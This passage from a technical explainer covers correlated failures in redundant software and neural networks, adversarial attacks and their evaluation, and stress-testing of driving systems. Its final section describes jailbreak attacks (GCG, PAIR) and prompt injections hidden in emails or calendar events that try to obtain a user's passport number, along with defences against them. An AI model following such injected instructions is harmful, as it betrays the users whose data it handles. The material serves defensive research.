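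Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right on just over 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding then led to wrong answers in borderline cases. One explanation Knight and Leveson consider is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

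Hard inputs can cause programs to fail together even if the programmers have nothing else in common. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random 10% of those and no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate that independence predicts.

Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the benefit of redundancy, not that redundancy was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. The million further tests produced 429 joint failures, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from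 387 to 131, but with fully independent failures it would have cut the average to less than one.

Voting among programs works somewhat better when different AI models write them. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs from different models raised the share of problems solved without any error from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

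### Networks trained separately

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the same effect in small image networks. They trained pairs of networks on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10 photographs, and varied whether the two shared their training data, design and method of setting the initial weights. The networks' errors correlated at 0.71 on letters and 0.73 on photographs when all three were the same, and at 0.58 and 0.65 when all three differed. Separate training data accounted for most of the reduction, while a different design made almost no difference.

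The most different pairs of networks had an average error rate of about 10% on letters. A correlation of 0.58 implies that both networks were wrong on about 6.5% of the letters, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent. The second network was therefore also wrong on roughly 60% of the letters that the first one got wrong.

The correlation was close to 1 for the images on which the two networks were most confident, and about 0.25 for those on which they were least confident. Comparing their outputs would therefore miss most of the mistakes that both networks make with high confidence, and a simple confidence check misses these too.

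These were small networks, but recent measurements on language models give similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used measures that limit the influence of outliers and found correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between different models' errors in estimating quantities. Models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than models from different families. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced this overlap, but using a model from another vendor did not reduce it further.

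### Attacks that transfer

Security researchers have also found evidence that networks share weaknesses. An attack transfers if it was made using one network, the surrogate, and also fools another, the target. If only the surrogate had the weakness, the altered pixels would affect the target much like random noise of the same size, which rarely changes a label. An attack that transfers therefore suggests that both networks have errors in the same direction from the original image.

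Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested how adversarial training affects transfer. They used a method designed to transfer well to create attacks on four small networks, with a budget of 16/255, and then tried the attacks on eight larger networks. Each network had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked ImageNet photographs, so lower accuracy means the attacks transferred better.

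| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks created on adversarially trained networks transferred better to both kinds of target. The difference was largest when the target was also adversarially trained, with accuracy falling from 48.1% to 13.2%. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on similar features, which gives them similar weaknesses.

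This is a warning for anyone planning to protect two redundant networks with the same defence. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy in fog, so two networks trained this way might also fail together more often in fog. Awad and colleagues tested only attacks, so an engineer would have to measure joint failures in fog separately.

Transfer rates can't replace that measurement, because they depend on the attacker's effort. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that deploying a retrained copy of a public network made transferred attacks less successful, but that attackers could recover much of the loss by training several surrogates.

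### Training networks to disagree

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, usually by averaging or voting. If an attack transfers easily between its members, the ensemble gives little protection, so researchers have tried to make the members differ. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes several such methods. Some make the members assign different probabilities to labels other than the top one, some identify the fragile features that each member uses, and others push the members' gradients with respect to the input pixels closer to perpendicular.

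A small image change $\delta$ raises the loss of network $i$ by about $g_i \cdot \delta$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. Suppose two networks have gradients of length 1 at right angles to each other. A change of Euclidean size $\epsilon$ along $g_1$ raises the first loss by $\epsilon$ and leaves the second unchanged, so the attack doesn't transfer. But an attacker who knows both networks can make a change of the same size halfway between the two gradients, which raises each loss by $0.71\epsilon$. Fooling both networks therefore takes a change only about 1.4 times as large as fooling one. For 20 such networks, the factor is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5.

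The benefit against random noise can be much greater. In the flat-boundary case from earlier, only the noise component perpendicular to a network's boundary affects whether it misclassifies the image. If two networks' boundaries are at right angles, these components of Gaussian noise are independent. When each network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, both misclassify only 0.01% of them, compared with 1% if the boundaries coincide. This reasoning doesn't extend to fog, which may move an image towards both boundaries.

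Some experimental evidence suggests that reducing the transfer of adversarial examples between members of an ensemble also makes the ensemble more robust to noise that no attacker chose. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports this result for LOTOS, a training method that reduces such transfer.

But forcing networks to differ can make each of them less accurate. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss when one network repeated the other's wrong answer. On letters, a mild penalty reduced the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut the networks' average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%. An engineer should therefore judge an ensemble by its combined error rate, not by how much its members disagree.

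### Networks that keep changing

A carmaker usually installs the same network in every car of a model, so an attacker can buy one car, extract the network and prepare attacks that work on all of them. Moving target defence replaces this fixed network with networks that differ between cars and change over time.

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, designed an early version for driver assistance. Each car makes its own set of networks, typically 20:

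1. The car's computer adds random changes to the weights of the factory network.
2. It retrains the altered network until its accuracy on separate test images stops improving, and repeats the process for each copy.
3. When the camera sees a road sign, the copies classify it, and the majority label becomes the answer.
4. If too many copies disagree, the system flags the image as a possible attack and can ask the driver.

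In a preliminary test, attacks created on one network fooled a newly trained one 7% to 17% of the time. With 20 copies, the system correctly labelled up to 98% of attacked road signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. Making the 20 copies for road signs took about 45 minutes on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, so an electric car could make them while charging.

These figures depend on a weak form of attack. Song and colleagues used the smallest changes that fooled the factory network, and found that larger changes transferred more often. In 2025, Awad and colleagues had far more success with larger changes designed to transfer. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023), Rashid and Such tested four moving target defences, including one with the same basic design as Song's, and evaded most of them. Researchers have continued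 to develop the idea. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) regularly replaces its whole pool of networks, and *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) applies the approach to detectors of falsified measurements.

The results on clean images are the most informative about accidents. Adding copies greatly improved the defence against attacks but hardly improved accuracy on clean images. Song and colleagues attribute the small accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 to the high correlation between the copies' outputs. Retraining changed the networks enough to disrupt an attack tailored to the original, but not enough to remove the mistakes they shared.

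Disagreement between the copies was more useful. The majority label was right on nearly all the clean images that the system didn't flag, but on only about 60% of those it did, so disagreement can signal ordinary errors that the vote doesn't correct. It also causes false alarms, and at a setting that stopped nearly all attacks on road signs, the system referred one clean sign in 25 to the driver.

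Constantly changing the network also makes safety testing harder. Each retrained copy is a new network, so test results and certificates for the factory version don't automatically apply to it. A carmaker would need an automatic test in the car strict enough to reject bad copies. Keeping the network secret brings no benefit against fog or glare that would justify this work.

### Cameras, lidar and joint failures

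Different sensors can reduce the correlation between errors because they record different information. A camera needs light from the scene, while lidar supplies its own and can still detect a pedestrian in the dark. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digits from different angles. The average correlation between errors was about 0.25, well below the figures for networks that saw identical images. If two pedestrian detectors with an error rate of one in 1,000 had this correlation, both would miss about one pedestrian in 4,000. Digits seen from different angles are only a rough substitute for a camera and a lidar, whose errors might be more or less correlated.

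If a car uses one network to process all its sensor data, an error in that network can affect the whole result, and there is no separate output to check it against. Using a separate network for each sensor gives outputs that can be compared. But having two kinds of sensor doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker, since researchers have also attacked systems that combine camera and lidar.

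When several networks give separate outputs, an engineer must decide how many have to agree. A car that brakes when any one network reports a pedestrian misses fewer people but brakes unnecessarily more often. If five networks each report a nonexistent pedestrian in 1% of frames, and these errors are independent, at least one does so in 4.9% of frames. Requiring three to agree nearly eliminates these false reports, but the car misses any pedestrian whom three of the networks miss.

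Proving that failures are independent is much harder than finding that they aren't. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that it would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that a perception system is safer than a human driver. Using two independent systems would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough for the full reduction would take about as many images as the direct test. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

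A much smaller test can reveal serious dependence. Among 100,000 pedestrians, a network that misses one in 1,000 will miss about 100. If a second network with the same error rate were independent, it would probably miss none of those 100, so even a few joint misses would be strong evidence against independence. An engineer should repeat the count separately at night, in rain and in fog, because a camera and a lidar that rarely fail together in clear weather may both fail when fog scatters the light they rely on.

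## What can safety testing take from the way security tests defences?

An engineer who wants to count joint failures in fog needs scenes in which the system fails, and these may be rare. Security researchers search for failures instead of waiting for them, and they distrust a search that finds nothing because they have seen many defences broken. Safety engineers have successfully adopted this kind of search for road images and simulated journeys, but they must also calculate how often a failure will occur.

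### Rules for testing a defence

Carlini and colleagues set out principles for testing a defence, four of which matter most here:

1. **State the threat model.** Critics then have to stay within it. If a defence claims to withstand changes up to a Euclidean size of 1.5, a larger change that fools it doesn't refute the claim.
2. **Assume the attacker knows the design.** This is the cryptographers' rule mentioned earlier, known as Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system.
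3. **Attack the finished defence with methods made for it.** Researchers tuned the existing attacks against older defences, so these attacks may fail against a new one for reasons that are easy to fix.
4. **Treat a failed attack as weak evidence.** It may only mean that someone ran the attack badly.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares the final adaptive attack to a model's final evaluation on test data. The attack comes after the developers have finished the design, and if they then change the defence, they need a new attack.

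Carlini and colleagues also list ways to check that an attack is working, though a worthless defence can still pass all of them. A larger perturbation budget should produce more errors, and a very large one should reduce accuracy to random guessing. If doubling the number of steps produces more errors, the attack stopped too early. If an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, the defence is probably masking gradients. Researchers should also combine attacks image by image, counting the model as fooled if any attack succeeds. Two attacks that each succeed on half the images may together succeed on all of them, and averaging their success rates would hide this.

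Most security testing practices also apply when there is no attacker. An engineer can state in advance which fog densities and sensor errors the system must handle, test the complete system, and repeat the search after each software update. If denser fog causes fewer failures, the test may be faulty. Knowing the design is also useful, but for a different reason than in security: it helps the tester find faults faster.

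### Thirteen defences, tested again

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Most of the defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks, but they had often reused one that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

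One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny input changes alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps about and its slope at any one point is useless to an attacker. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slopes at 20,000 random points around the image before each step of their attack. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%, which showed that adding the defence had made adversarial training worse.

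Another defence added noise to each input and rejected the input if the network's scores changed too much. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues allowed for the noise and altered images until their scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught none of these altered images.

They found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and concluded that people have to tailor adaptive attacks by hand.

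### A standard set of attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated what they could. The result was AutoAttack, the set of four attacks mentioned earlier, which needs no tuning:

- Two versions of projected gradient descent start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a ratio of score differences, which still gives useful slopes when a network is so confident that those of the ordinary loss round to zero.
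- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and credits a network for an image only if all four fail. Of 49 networks from published defences, 48 were less accurate under AutoAttack than their developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight of those. One network kept 89.5% accuracy against the first version of gradient descent in the suite but 0% against the second, which shows why a suite needs attacks of different kinds.

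Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test rather than a final one. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a network with the k-Winners-Take-All defence from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, but a tailored attack reduced the accuracy of a similar network to 0.16%.

Fixed safety tests for vehicles have the same limitation. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha et al., 2018) credits standard vehicle tests with improving airbags and seat belts, but describes them as less effective for complex software because they don't adapt to the system.

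### Searching for errors in road images

A tester who alters a road image also has to know the right response to the new image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, avoided labelling each image by comparing several networks trained for the same task. If they disagree, at least one is probably wrong. DeepXplore starts from an image to which all the networks give the label $c$, picks one network $j$, and follows the gradient to increase

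$$\sum_{k\ne j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to label $c$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The last term is the output of a unit $n$ that no test has yet activated. It steers the search towards unused parts of the networks. Pei and colleagues call the share of units activated so far "neuron coverage".

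Suppose three networks each give "car" a probability of 90%. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and the last term left out, the score is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. A change that lowers two networks to 80% and the third to 20% raises the score to 1.4.

DeepXplore can make large changes to a picture if they resemble real ones. It can brighten or darken the whole picture, cover one small rectangle, or add dark specks like dirt on a lens. One driving network correctly turned left in a road scene but steered right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. Across 15 networks for images, driving and malware detection, DeepXplore found thousands of errors, on average about one a second on a laptop. But networks often make the same mistakes, as the research on redundancy shows, and DeepXplore can't detect an error shared by all the networks it compares.

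Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, instead checked whether a network's own steering stayed steady. Rain or mild blur doesn't move the road, so the steering angle should hardly change. DeepTest reports an error when an altered image breaks the rule

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's steering angle for image $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle after change $t$, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images. With $\lambda = 5$, the squared error may be up to five times that average.

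The tool found 6,339 errors in three networks from a public self-driving competition, and a manual check classed 130 of them as false alarms. One network's errors in fog made up 4,112 of the total. These counts are not error rates, and they depend on the threshold $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 10 cut the number of fog errors across all three networks from 4,448 to 2,801.

Tian and colleagues then retrained one network on some of the altered images. On altered images left out of the retraining, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and its error on the original images did not rise. But the same photo-editing effects produced both the training and test images. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, and for the same reason this result is weak evidence that retraining helps in real fog.

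### Searching for the most likely crash

A single wrong steering command may do no harm if the car corrects it a moment later. Engineers therefore also search simulations of whole journeys for sequences of events that end in a crash. A crash is always possible, for example if an oncoming car swerves at the last moment, so a search for any crash may find only very unlikely cases.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the most likely failure. A learning program controls the random disturbances in a simulator. It receives a reward for causing a collision, or a penalty that grows with the distance between the vehicles if they miss. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances reduce its total reward. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the program learns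 to favour likely sequences.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. In 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond to an alert. For the other 82 encounters, they couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

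The 18% describes the search and does not estimate the risk to passengers. Estimates of that risk came from much larger simulations. In one set of 75 million encounters, the near-collision rate was 3.6 per 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 per 10,000 with the older system.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of search to a commercial self-driving truck system from Torc Robotics. Most earlier tests had used simple research planners, which are much easier to crash. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The standard deviation of the error along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance between them, so at 50 metres it is 2 metres.

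They compared random errors with two searches, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. The second trains a generator of error sequences, keeps the 30% of sequences that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains on those, and repeats. Each search had 1,000 training runs before the test below. A log-probability closer to zero means the errors were more likely.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability |
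|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing produced far more collisions than the diffusion method, but they were less varied, tending to follow one pattern, and less plausible, because they required less probable errors. Warner and colleagues examined nine of the diffusion method's collisions and judged that the planner was at fault in five and that the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other four. When they moved the cut-in point 5 metres closer or further away, the trained stress-testing program still caused a collision in all 200 runs.

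The 94.6% and 3.1% figures are not crash rates, because the searches chose the errors. The 2,000 random runs are better evidence of the rate. None ended in a collision, which implies at 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 670 such runs would. This limit applies only to this scenario and its assumed errors. Warner and colleagues set the errors to the maximum that a sensor specification would allow, without measuring a real sensor, and did not test how well the simulation matches the road.

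### Turning found failures into a failure rate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) notes that standards and regulation increasingly expect automated vehicles to cause far fewer accidents than human drivers, so developers need to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. A list of crashes found by a search doesn't provide that estimate. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that failure rates can also mislead unless researchers show that those rates reflect real conditions.

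Ordinary random simulation estimates the failure rate directly, but it needs about $1/(p\varepsilon^2)$ runs to estimate a probability $p$ with a relative error of $\varepsilon$. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs, an estimate with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million runs.

Importance sampling deliberately makes dangerous conditions more common, then gives each resulting failure a smaller weight. If $p_0(x)$ is the probability of scenario $x$ in normal traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the altered simulation, the estimate from $N$ runs is

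$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_0(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i\text{ ends in a crash}].$$

The last factor is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a large sensor error normally occurs in one run in 10,000, and a truck crashes in half of those runs and in no others. The true crash rate is one in 20,000. An engineer alters the simulation so that half the runs contain a large error. Of 1,000 runs, about 250 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. Its standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need nearly 7 million runs for the same precision, and 1,000 runs would probably produce no crash.

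Nobody knows in advance which conditions to make more common, so O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find them. It runs a batch of scenarios, picks the most dangerous 1%, shifts the simulation towards them, and repeats. They simulated six vehicles on a 2-kilometre stretch of a Californian motorway, with traffic behaviour learned from recordings, and counted moments when a collision was a fraction of a second away.

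For a camera-based driving network, 50,000 weighted runs gave an estimate of 59 dangerous events per million runs, with a standard error of 18. The same number of ordinary runs gave an estimate of 113, with a standard error of 46. Finding the dangerous conditions had taken another 20,000 runs, so weighting still reduced the number of runs needed, but by much less than in the truck example. For a second driving network, finding the dangerous conditions took 500,000 runs. At the rarest danger level in that test, ordinary simulation with the same total number of runs would have given a more precise estimate.

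Another method, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one run in ten brings two vehicles within 20 metres, one in ten of those brings them within 10 metres, and so on through five stages that end in a crash. The crash probability is then $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. With 1,000 runs at each stage, the relative error would be about 21% if the runs were independent. Ordinary simulation would need more than 2 million runs for the same precision. The real error is larger than 21%, because the program creates runs for each stage by slightly varying those that passed the previous one. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing of driving systems, said they already use similar techniques but still find scenarios with many variables difficult.

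### When the estimate is wrong

Importance sampling can give a precise but badly wrong answer if the altered simulation leaves out a cause of failure. Suppose another driver swerves in one run in 1,000, and this makes the truck crash half the time. Adding these crashes brings the true crash rate to about one in 1,800. If the altered simulation never produces a swerve, the estimate is still one in 20,000, and the standard error does not reflect the missing crashes. A search that keeps finding the same kind of crash, as adaptive stress testing did with the truck, makes this mistake more likely.

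Drawing some runs from normal traffic reduces the risk. If 10% of the runs are ordinary, every scenario that can occur in normal traffic has some chance of appearing, and no crash can have a weight above 10. In the example, 20,000 ordinary runs would include about ten swerve crashes. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error limits that hold for a finite number of runs. These limits suit a safety case better than a standard error that is reliable only for large samples. They cover sampling error but not mistakes in the model of normal traffic.

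Those mistakes directly affect the estimated crash rate. If large sensor errors occur in one run in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the crash rate in the first truck example is one in 2,000. An engineer who learns this from vehicle records can correct the estimate by changing the weights, without repeating the simulation. But if the simulator can't produce a condition, such as fog that scatters a lidar's light, changing the weights can't account for crashes in that condition.

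## Which of these defences carry over to language models?

The defences described so far protect networks that label images, steer vehicles or process measurements. Developers of language models have adapted most of them to text, with mixed success. Trained classifiers that monitor conversations have carried over best, and designs from computer security can limit the harm when an attacker fools the model. Filtering out odd-looking text and taking a vote among the model's responses to altered copies of a prompt stop some automated attacks, but are much weaker against attacks in ordinary language. Few experiments measure whether any of these defences also reduces unintended harm.

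In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page.

### Why text differs from images

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can brighten a pixel very slightly but can't make a similarly small change to a token. A program can calculate which small changes to the numbers representing each token would help the attack, but the changed numbers usually don't match any real token, so the program has to try many real ones. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimate that such attacks take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images.

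Text also has no agreed measure of a small change. Adding "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning unchanged. Attackers also have little reason to keep their changes small, because nobody compares the prompt with an original. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change. But that limit doesn't stop people from writing jailbreaks by hand through trial and error.

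Researchers often test defences with two automated attacks, GCG and PAIR. GCG adds a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request. PAIR uses a second language model to write and revise prompts in ordinary language. A defence can stop one attack and barely affect the other.

### Filters for improbable text

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, so it can also measure how unusual a prompt is. The usual measure is perplexity. For a prompt of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

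$$\log(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25, their perplexity is about 3.2. If each has a probability of one in 1,000, their perplexity is 1,000. A perplexity filter rejects prompts that score above a threshold. A stricter version checks each run of ten tokens separately, so that a fluent opening can't hide a string of gibberish.

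Jain and colleagues set the perplexity threshold just high enough to let through every plain harmful request in their test set. On five small models, the filters caught at least 99% of the prompts that GCG had altered. They also tried an attack that aimed for both a harmful answer and low perplexity. As they gave more weight to low perplexity, the attack soon became less effective than the plain request. This was encouraging, because the same strategy had easily beaten detectors of adversarial images.

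The basic filter also flagged 6% of harmless prompts, and the stricter one flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a filter that refuses every prompt it flags, but a developer could instead send flagged prompts to another defence.

The protection from perplexity filters didn't extend to fluent attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind tested such a filter on injections against Gemini 2.0. With the threshold set to reject 1% of harmless texts, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though the attackers had prepared it without the filter. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) also notes that these filters easily catch attacks such as GCG but are less effective against others. The filter detects a side effect of one attack, much like the image detector that relied on the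 blank borders of handwritten digits.

When used for safety, a perplexity filter detects unfamiliar text. It might catch a garbled scan or a corrupted file, but it does not protect against a harmful answer to a fluent question.

### Paraphrasing and splitting tokens

Image purifiers rebuild a picture to try to remove the attacker's pattern. The equivalent for text is to have another language model paraphrase the prompt. Jain and colleagues tested this on three small models, with ChatGPT as the paraphraser. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer.

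| Model | Plain harmful request | Attacked request | Attacked request, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Jain and colleagues found that paraphrasing almost cancelled the effect of the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped little with Alpaca, which answered nearly every harmful request even without an attack. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless prompts by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model can design an attack that survives paraphrasing intact.

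In Google DeepMind's tests, paraphrasing was only slightly effective against prompt injection. A likely reason is that a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text, including any instruction written in ordinary language.

A milder method splits some tokens into smaller pieces, for example "studying" into "study" and "ing", to break up patterns that depend on exact tokens. It cut the success rate of attacks on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. But it also raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna answered when there was no attack, from 6% to 11%, a trade-off similar to the one that adversarial training produces in fog. Jain and colleagues suggest that Vicuna had learned to refuse harmful requests in their usual form and was worse at refusing them when their tokens were split.

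### Voting over altered prompts

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted the idea to text:

1. The program makes several copies of the prompt and changes a small share of the characters in each at random.
2. The model answers every copy, and a separate check decides whether each answer is harmful.
3. The program takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers that agree with the result.

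The method works because GCG's strings are fragile. Some ways of changing 10% of their characters cut the attack's success below 1%. With more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. With two copies, it reduced success to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2.

Voting amplifies whatever a single altered copy tends to do. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the answer to one altered copy is harmless. With $N$ copies, the defence succeeds with probability

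$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8, a vote over 11 copies succeeds about 99% of the time. But if the attack survives most random changes and $\alpha$ is only 0.4, the same vote succeeds about 25% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

Robey and colleagues calculate $\alpha$ by assuming that an attack fails whenever at least $k$ of its added characters change. This makes their guarantee weaker than the image theorem, which covers every change within a stated distance. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only attacks that are fragile in the assumed way, and attacks in ordinary language often aren't, because a sentence with a few typing errors is still readable. SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success by 60% on average across four models, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter, but this was far short of its effect on GCG.

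Ten copies take about ten times as much computation as one, and the random changes damage ordinary prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed in each, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that can return the answer to the unaltered prompt avoided such a loss on an instruction-following test. Several successors use another language model to judge answers or paraphrase prompts. *Smoothed Embeddings* points out that this adds considerable computation and that the extra model may need defending too.

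A user's typing errors are a mild form of the same random changes. Adding more such changes is unlikely to help a model that faces no attacker.

### Training on attacked prompts

Adversarial training was the most durable defence for images, but it is harder to apply to language models because attacks take longer to generate. An image attack may need ten gradient steps, while a single attack string can take hours to produce. Jain and colleagues therefore trained on human-written harmful prompts paired with refusals. When they fine-tuned Alpaca on data containing 20% such prompts, the share of plain harmful requests it answered fell from 95% to 89%. When an attack string was added to the requests, the share fell only from 96% to 95%.

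Google DeepMind later used far more computation. Its researchers used automated attackers to generate thousands of successful injections, paired each injection with a response that ignored the hidden instruction and did what the user had asked, and trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs. They then attacked the new model with three methods in two situations, one with instructions hidden in an email and the other with instructions hidden in a calendar event. In both, the attacker tried to obtain the user's passport number.

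Across the six combinations, the average attack success rate fell from 89% against Gemini 2.0 to 42% against Gemini 2.5. The gains were very uneven. In the calendar test, the success rate of an attack that searches among random tokens fell from 98.6% to zero, but that of the strongest attack in ordinary language fell only from 100% to 94.6%. Some protection therefore extended to the calendar tool, which had not been part of the training. The researchers suspect that the newer model's greater ability also made it easier to steer with ordinary language, which would hide part of the benefit of training.

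Gemini 2.5 looked much more resistant when tested with old attacks. On a set of injections that the researchers had prepared against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Without new attacks made for Gemini 2.5, they would have overestimated its resistance, the same mistake that the rules for adaptive testing of image defences are meant to prevent.

The trained model still matched other leading models in a public ranking of general quality. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always reduce ordinary performance, as it often does in image networks, perhaps because these injections were only part of a much larger training programme.

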